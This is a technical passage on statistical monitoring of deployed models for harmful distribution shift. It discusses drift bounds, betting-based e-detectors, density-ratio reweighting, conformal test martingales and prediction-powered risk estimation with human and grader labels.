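No method can do much better. One system might always fail 1% of the time, while another's failure rate started rising by $\Delta=10^{-6}$ per request $w=3{,}900$ requests ago and is now 1.39%. The KL divergence between their logs is about $w^3\Delta^2/(6\sigma^2)$, which is at most 1, where $\sigma^2=0.0099$ is the variance of one loss. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, any test to tell the two logs apart has error probabilities that sum to at least 0.18. A bound that is valid for the rising system must be at least 1.39% in 95% of its logs, so it must also be that high in at least 13% of the steady system's logs. The error therefore has to grow like $\Delta^{1/3}$.

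The weak point is $\Delta$. The operator can estimate how fast the risk moved in the past but, by the argument of the previous subsection, cannot use any log to rule out a jump tomorrow.

### Monitoring for harmful shift

If jumps are possible, an operator can at least try to notice them quickly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance, and ignore changes in the data that do the system no harm. Let $R_S$ be the system's risk on data like those it was validated on, and $R_T^{(t)}$ its average risk over the first $t$ deployment rounds. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the hypotheses are

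$$H_0:\ R_T^{(t)}\le R_S+\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }t,\qquad H_1:\ R_T^{(t)}>R_S+\varepsilon\ \text{ for some }t .$$

The operator computes an upper confidence bound on $R_S$ from a labelled validation sample, with error probability $\delta_S$. During deployment she updates a time-uniform lower bound on $R_T^{(t)}$, with error probability $\delta_T$, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus $\varepsilon$. Under $H_0$ this can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$.

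Podkopaev and Ramdas can use betting bounds when the deployment risk is constant, but when it drifts they switch to an empirical Bernstein bound averaged over $\lambda$, which allows the mean to change.

Their simulations use two overlapping classes of data points and a classifier that is optimal when 25% of the data belong to class 1. By their formula, the classifier's error is 12.7% at that share and rises by 2.7 percentage points for each 10-percentage-point increase in class 1's share. With 1,000 validation data points and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the tests based on tighter confidence bounds detected more of the harmful shifts, and detected them sooner.

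In the drift experiment, the share of class 1 rises by ten points after every 200 observations, and the test consistently detects the harm. But the hypothesis concerns the running average of the error, which lags behind the current error. The current error passes the tolerated 17.7% after 400 observations, while the running average passes it only after about 940, when the current error is already 23%. $H_0$ is true until then, so even an operator who knew every risk exactly would have to wait that long to reject it.

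Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. For handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, the only consistently harmful corruption shown was shifting the digit sideways or up and down, which a person would probably find the least disturbing. For a classifier of small colour photographs that outputs a set of possible labels, they allowed coverage to fall by 5 points, and only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced it by more. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alarms for the harmless corruptions.

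### Detection delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the number of requests between a change and the alarm. Suppose the monitor tests whether the failure rate stays at or below 2% in every round, and the rate jumps to 5%. A bettor who knows both rates multiplies her wealth by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.969 after each success. Her wealth is a supermartingale as long as the rate is at most 2%. After the jump, the logarithm of her wealth grows by 0.0163 per request on average, so she needs about 180 requests to turn £1 into £20. If the rate rises only to 3%, a bettor who knows that rate needs about 1,350. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that the expected delay of their method depends inversely on the size of the increase in risk.

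A bettor who has been betting since launch loses nearly everything during a long good period and has to win it back. One remedy is to let a new bettor start with £1 at every request, and to raise an alarm when the total wealth $M_t$ of all the bettors reaches a threshold $A$. While the system is healthy, the expected total grows by at most £1 per request, so $M_t-t$ is a supermartingale. If $\tau$ is the time of the first alarm, then

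$$A\le\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo call such processes e-detectors. With $A=10{,}000$, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 requests. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because a healthy system that restarts its monitor after each alarm could still have about a hundred false alarms in a million requests.

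In exchange, the delay does not depend on when the change comes. In the example, a bettor who starts at the moment of the change reaches £10,000 after about 570 requests. To keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, the operator could instead give the bettor who starts at request $k$ an error probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$. A change at the millionth request would then take about 1,900 requests to detect. Occasional false alarms do little harm if each leads only to a few extra checks, but if an alarm takes the system offline, the operator may prefer the stricter guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the stricter guarantee under every process that a given model of normal behaviour allows.

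### Reweighting old data to match new requests

An operator may know how her requests are changing before she has labels for the new ones. If only the mix of requests changes, she can reweight the old log to estimate the new risk. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the old data and $P$ the distribution of the new data. Weighting by the density ratio $r^*=dP/dQ$ gives the new risk as an average over the old data, $R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_Q[r^*(Z)f(Z,\theta)]$. Inverse-propensity weights correct for a change in how actions are chosen in much the same way.

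Answer B in the bandit example fails on 1% of easy requests and 3% of hard ones. If the share of hard requests again rises from 50% to 80%, easy requests get a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and hard ones $0.8/0.5=1.6$, and the weighted failure rate is 2.6%, which is correct. But if the failure rate on hard requests also doubles to 6%, the true rate is 5% and the weighted estimate is still 2.6%. The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the distribution of the outcome for each input does not. This assumption cannot be tested with unlabelled data alone.

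In practice, the operator has to estimate the ratio as well. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* trains a neural network $r_\theta$ to do this and splits the error into two parts:

$$R_P(\rho)-\hat R_t(\rho)=b(\rho)+s_t(\rho).$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the average loss on the log, weighted by $r_\theta$. The sampling error $s_t$ is the gap between this average and its expected value, and the ratio bias $b$ is the gap between that expected value and the true risk on the new data. The PAC-Bayes certificate covers only the sampling error. The ratio bias is at most the root-mean-square error of the ratio times the root-mean-square loss, but computing this bound requires knowing the true ratio $r^*$. In a test where $r^*$ was known, the best network had an error of 0.08. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the root-mean-square loss is 0.1, so the bias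 could be as large as 0.8 percentage points, however long the log is.

The weights also reduce the effective sample size. In the same test, the two distributions were normal with different means. If the means differ by 1.5 standard deviations, 10,000 old observations have an effective sample size of about 1,050, and if they differ by 2, about 180.

The preprint tests what happens when the assumption fails, using real data from a bank's marketing calls over time and census income data from pairs of US states, with ten random seeds each. On the three splits where the share of positive labels did not change, the fixed-time certificate always covered the error measured on the new data. When that share moved by 6, 14 and 42 points, the certificate covered the error in 40%, 30% and none of the runs, respectively.

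The anytime version has a better median coverage, at 100%, but its coverage on the bank data is only 2.5%. On one pair of states, coverage rose from 30% to 77%, which the preprint attributes to the wider bound at small sample sizes. The preprint describes the extra width as an iterated logarithm, but its formula adds terms that grow like $2\log t$, which amount to 16.4 on the scale of the KL term at 32,000 observations. The extra width happens to offset some of the ratio bias, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

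### Monitors that test whether anything has changed

A conformal test martingale tests for any change in the data, harmful or not. It ranks each new score, such as a prediction error, among recent scores and converts the rank into a p-value. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform, and the test bets against uniformity. One bet multiplies wealth by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, a factor with mean 1 when $p$ is uniform. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it.

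Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested such a monitor on five real data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three frozen forecasting models made the predictions, a small adapter corrected them online, and the monitor determined when the adapter should react to drift. If the scores were exchangeable, Ville's inequality would keep the false-alarm probability of each run below the 5% limit, so at most about 7 of the 135 runs would be expected to raise an alarm. All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each.

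The monitor's code alone does not explain this, since at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm on independent synthetic scores. But when Han and Qu fed the whole pipeline synthetic data with no drift, all 60 runs did. The pipeline's own scores were therefore not exchangeable, although this test does not show which part of the pipeline caused this. On the real streams, one source of dependence is that each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next.

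E-detectors did not solve the problem. When replayed on the same p-values, one of them raised a median of 320 false alarms per run, at a threshold that should have produced between one and five.

The alarms also increased error on the weather stream, where they repeatedly triggered the drift response. At one point, one model's error was twelve times what it was with the same adapter and no monitor. With the other two models, the corrections diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the divergence to the part of the response that reset the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty. The corrections no longer diverged when labels arrived 96 steps late, but the monitored adapter still did worse than the unmonitored one.

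The 135 runs are not fully independent, because they replay the same five streams with different seeds and settings. Still, the result fits the theory. Real streams are rarely exchangeable, so most of these alarms correctly rejected exchangeability, a hypothesis that did not need testing. A martingale bound on the risk does not assume exchangeability, so it avoids this failure.

Weighted conformal martingales, a 2025 extension, instead relax the hypothesis being tested. They weight each earlier score by its density ratio before ranking the new one. If the ratios are correct, the p-values stay uniform when the mix of requests changes, and the monitor's wealth tends to grow only when something else changes. The ratios are again hard to estimate.

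Monitoring did better in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), which compares rules for rebuilding forecasting models. In its runs on a subsample of the series, rebuilding when a monitor signaled was never worse than rebuilding on a fixed schedule. A simpler trigger based on the gap in forecast scores did about as well at horizons of six to twelve steps.

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from simulated deployments. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, using synthetic streams and stored scores from the Qwen2.5 model. Valid designs had a false-alarm rate of at most 4.0%, within the 5% limit. Recertifying the system after each of 100 updates, with a full 5% error allowed each time, led to a 99% chance of at least one alarm or failed certificate. A monitor that set its permitted error rate after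 seeing the outcome raised false alarms 15% of the time. The simulations confirm that the conditions matter, but they cannot show how often real users would break them.

### Late, missing and machine-made labels

All of these methods except reweighting require labels showing which recent outputs failed. If labels arrive late, the operator can apply a time-uniform bound to the requests whose labels are complete. The certificate is still valid, but it describes an older period. If labels arrive $d$ requests late and the risk drifts by at most $\Delta$ per request, the operator must add $d\Delta$ to the bound on the next request's risk. With $\Delta=10^{-6}$ and a delay of 10,000 requests, this adds one percentage point.

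If confirmed successes come back within a day and failures take a month to surface, using only the labels that have arrived will make the system look better than it is. Counting every unlabelled output as a failure is safe, but with 100 known failures and 500 missing labels in 10,000 requests, it raises the observed failure rate from 1% to 6%. It is better to choose at random, before seeing the outputs, which ones to check. If she checks suspicious outputs more often, she can weight each result by the inverse of its probability of being checked.

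An automatic grader can label everything, but a bound computed from its labels certifies the rate at which the grader reports failures. If the grader misses half of the failures, the certificate can be far too low. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a large number of machine labels with a few human ones. As GLIDE describes the method, the estimate for each batch is

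$$\hat R=\bar Y+\eta\left(\bar G_{\text{unchecked}}-\bar G_{\text{checked}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the failure rate that humans found in the outputs they checked, and $\bar G$ is the rate the grader reported on the unchecked or the checked outputs. The weight $\eta$ may depend only on earlier batches. If humans check a random part of each batch, a constant bias in the grader cancels.

Suppose humans check 500 of 10,000 outputs and find 10 failures. The grader flags those 10 and 6 others, which is 3.2% of the checked outputs, and it flags 3.0% of the unchecked ones. With $\eta=1$, the estimate is $2.0-0.2=1.8\%$, and its standard error is 17% smaller than that of the human labels alone. With the best $\eta$, about 0.6, the standard error is 36% smaller, as if humans had checked 1,200 outputs. When failures are rare, the grader has to be very accurate to help at $\eta=1$, because it makes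 the estimate worse if it disagrees with the humans more often than the system fails.

Batch size also matters, because GLIDE treats each batch's estimate as one observation in $[0,1]$. When $\delta=0.05$, its lower bound on the running risk after $t$ batches is at least $4.5/t$ below the observed average, even if the batches never vary. After a year of weekly batches, the gap is at least 8.7 percentage points, so a monitor with a 2% threshold could raise an alarm only if the observed average exceeded 10.7%. An operator who needs to detect a rise from 1% to 5% should use much smaller batches, or enter the human-checked outputs one at a time.
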